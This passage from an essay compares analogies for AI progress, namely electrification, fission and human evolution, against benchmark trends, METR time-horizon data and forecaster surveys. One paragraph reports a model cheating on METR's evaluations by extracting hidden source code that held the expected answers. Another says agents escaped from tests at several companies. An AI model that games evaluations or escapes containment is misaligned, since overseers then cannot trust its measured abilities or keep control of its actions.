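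Points don't have a doubling time, but Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then mean a doubling every 4.3 months, close to the other estimates. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both measures rely on tasks that a computer can grade.

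Progress may also look different depending on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looks only at released models can argue for a single step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the data look more like steady acceleration. A company's delay in releasing models could therefore make gradual change look like a sudden jump to outsiders.

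### What the trends leave out

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Progress had not sped up on a fourth measure, in which the model works without outside tools, but that measure had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

METR's November update tried to measure work that is harder to check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of what AI researchers do, so the test-design result is more relevant to research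 automation than another coding score would be.

Models can also distort the measurement by cheating. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

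Naam objects that even an accurate score on these tasks exaggerates what models do at work. OpenAI and Google have published success rates for tasks that their staff give to AI. He estimates from these rates that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure is adjusted for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. The benchmark trends imply tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was predictable, because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times as fast.

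A constant thirty-three-fold gap would matter less than it appears, because it is only about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's real work lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend.

OpenAI's figures are less discouraging at lower success rates. *Research acceleration*, its November update, reports that success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 percent. If the rate on the shorter tasks rose linearly, it passed 35 percent around early July. The rate on the longer tasks reached 35 percent in October, so the length of task that models complete 35 percent of the time doubled in a little over three months, about as fast as METR's horizons.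 This calculation is crude because the mix of tasks may have changed, but both results could be right if models are quickly getting better at long tasks while still failing unpredictably at short ones.

Whether progress is smooth is hard to judge because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, nobody has a scale on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, the way each extra degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. Going from 90 to 95 percent on an exam halves the errors and may matter far more than going from 40 to 45. How smooth progress looks also depends on the trend used for comparison. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of steady exponential growth in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the steeper curve that warship sizes had been following.

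Smooth growth to date may favour electrification over human evolution only slightly, and most of the evidence that could settle the question has yet to arrive. To use illustrative numbers again, someone comparing the two analogies might give smooth growth to date a probability of 0.9 under electrification and 0.7 under evolution, since growth under the evolution analogy would also look smooth until a model crossed some unknown threshold. The ratio is about 1.3, which moves even odds to 56 percent for electrification. If models passed the best human researchers and growth stayed smooth, she might give that a probability of 0.9 under electrification but only 0.2 under evolution, and the ratio would be 4.5.

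### Feedback, delay, accidents and containment

The discovery of fission and the pursuit of fusion power lead to opposite predictions about whether advances in AI will speed up further AI research. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before favours the fission analogy, although the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, attribute much of the acceleration to growth in spending and other inputs. The test would be cleaner if spending levelled off, because continued acceleration would then be very unlikely under the fusion analogy.

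The delay between invention and widespread use may eventually help us choose between electrification and Hanson's growth modes as analogies for AI, but it doesn't yet. More American firms used AI in 2026, while the share of companies reporting any effect on profit stayed flat. Proponents of both analogies expected the early years to look like this, so the evidence barely favours either. The share of working hours that involve AI will be more informative. If it reached half by 2029, that would be hard to reconcile with the pace at which electric motors were adopted.

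In 2026, agents escaped from tests at several companies and did little damage. These small accidents count somewhat against any analogy in which disaster arrives without warning. They don't show whether a large accident will follow, because small ones are likely either way. Electrical fires became less of a threat because insurers and engineers learned from them, so the main evidence to look for is whether the same kind of escape keeps happening after companies have tried to prevent it.

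By Amodei's estimate, America's lead over China in AI is much shorter than the four-year lead it had over the Soviet Union with the atomic bomb. This favours analogies with technologies that spread regardless of what their inventors wanted. If governments restricted advanced chips and the lead grew to several years, the nuclear analogy would look much stronger.

### Taking the date from one case and the harm from another

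Different analogies can suit different questions, so there is no need to choose only one. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) uses nuclear technology as a guide to the worst outcomes, the Industrial Revolution as a guide to work and productivity, and the past fifty years of computing as a guide to who gets to use AI and who controls it. Personal computers, the internet and mobile phones each gave ordinary users a new ability, while a few companies kept most of the profit. Makrehchi expects AI's typical effects to be predictable and governable, but thinks its rare worst effects could be catastrophic.

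Makrehchi also proposes five tests of whether AI has left the normal pattern of technological change:

- Do simple trends still predict how well new models perform?
- Do systems improve their own training without human oversight?
- Do audits and incident reports reduce harm faster than new harms appear?
- Do computation, energy and data still limit progress?
- Do labour markets, schools and laws adapt within years, or do changes overwhelm them within months?

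These questions are sensible, but most lack a threshold, so two people could score the same year differently. The first is also a poor test of danger, because even a perfectly predictable trend can lead to a model that helps someone build a weapon, and the forecast would show only the timing.

He finds no true singularity in history, because societies eventually absorbed even the largest shocks. One of his examples is the exchange of crops, animals and diseases between the Old and New Worlds after 1492. But the states and markets that absorbed that shock were mostly European, and the Aztec Empire did not survive it. History is also recorded by survivors, so it cannot include a shock that nobody survived.

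Still, his approach is reasonable, and it resolves some arguments. Someone can consistently expect offices to adopt AI over thirty years, as factories adopted motors, and a terrorist to misuse it within five, because a terrorist, unlike an office, doesn't have to reorganise first.

A forecast can take its timeline from one analogy and its severity from another only if the two are compatible. Electricity's harms stayed small partly because it spread slowly enough for engineers to fix each fault before building the next power station. Someone who expects AI to transform the economy in five years therefore can't cite electricity as evidence that AI's harms will also stay small.

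### What forecasters expect

Forecasters can combine all of this evidence, and several groups publish predicted dates. The website Metaculus combines predictions from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

| Forecast | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
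| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 |

The two Metaculus dates are four years apart because the questions use different definitions. Much the same people answer both, but the harder question requires, among other things, a system that can control a robot well enough to assemble a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses another standard, under which an AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. A model that excels at mathematics but runs meetings badly would not qualify.

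The estimates in the last two rows assume that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median estimate for the chance of this agreement was 80 percent. Their answers therefore imply roughly half that, or 40 percent, by 2050, and AGI becomes more likely than not only after that year.

By contrast, the experts and the superforecasters answered the same question, so the three-year gap between their answers reflects different judgements of the evidence. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. It also ran the survey in April and May, before the Hugging Face attack and METR's findings at Anthropic.

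The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also disagrees with Naam about evidence, though both care about when AI can do long research tasks by itself. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. If AI can complete tasks that take a working week in September 2026, that pace reaches tasks that take a working year in the second half of 2028. Naam starts from tasks inside companies and gets a much later date. *AI 2027* has a mixed record so far. It had models completing tasks that take months by late 2026, which is too fast even by the benchmarks. But Mowshowitz notes that research speed at Anthropic doubled several months earlier than in the scenario.

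Other disputes would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on it as the model that marked the creation of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra scored 99.9 percent on a set of unfamiliar puzzles with software designed around it, but 62.7 percent with the standard software. The organisation that runs the test said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Nobody disputes either score, but people disagree about whether solving new puzzles is enough to count as AGI, and more puzzle scores will not settle that.

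The analogies give dates in roughly the same range. Counting forward from 2026 by the time between the discovery of fission and the Trinity test gives 2033. Hanson's industrial mode would end between 2030 and mid-century, and if AI spread at the pace of electric motors, it would reach half of working hours around 2045. This overlap does not confirm the dates, because many forecasters know these comparisons and may have used them, and because the dates are for different events. Metaculus's 2032 is for a single system passing a set of tests, while 2045 is for a change in how half of all work gets done, so both could be right.
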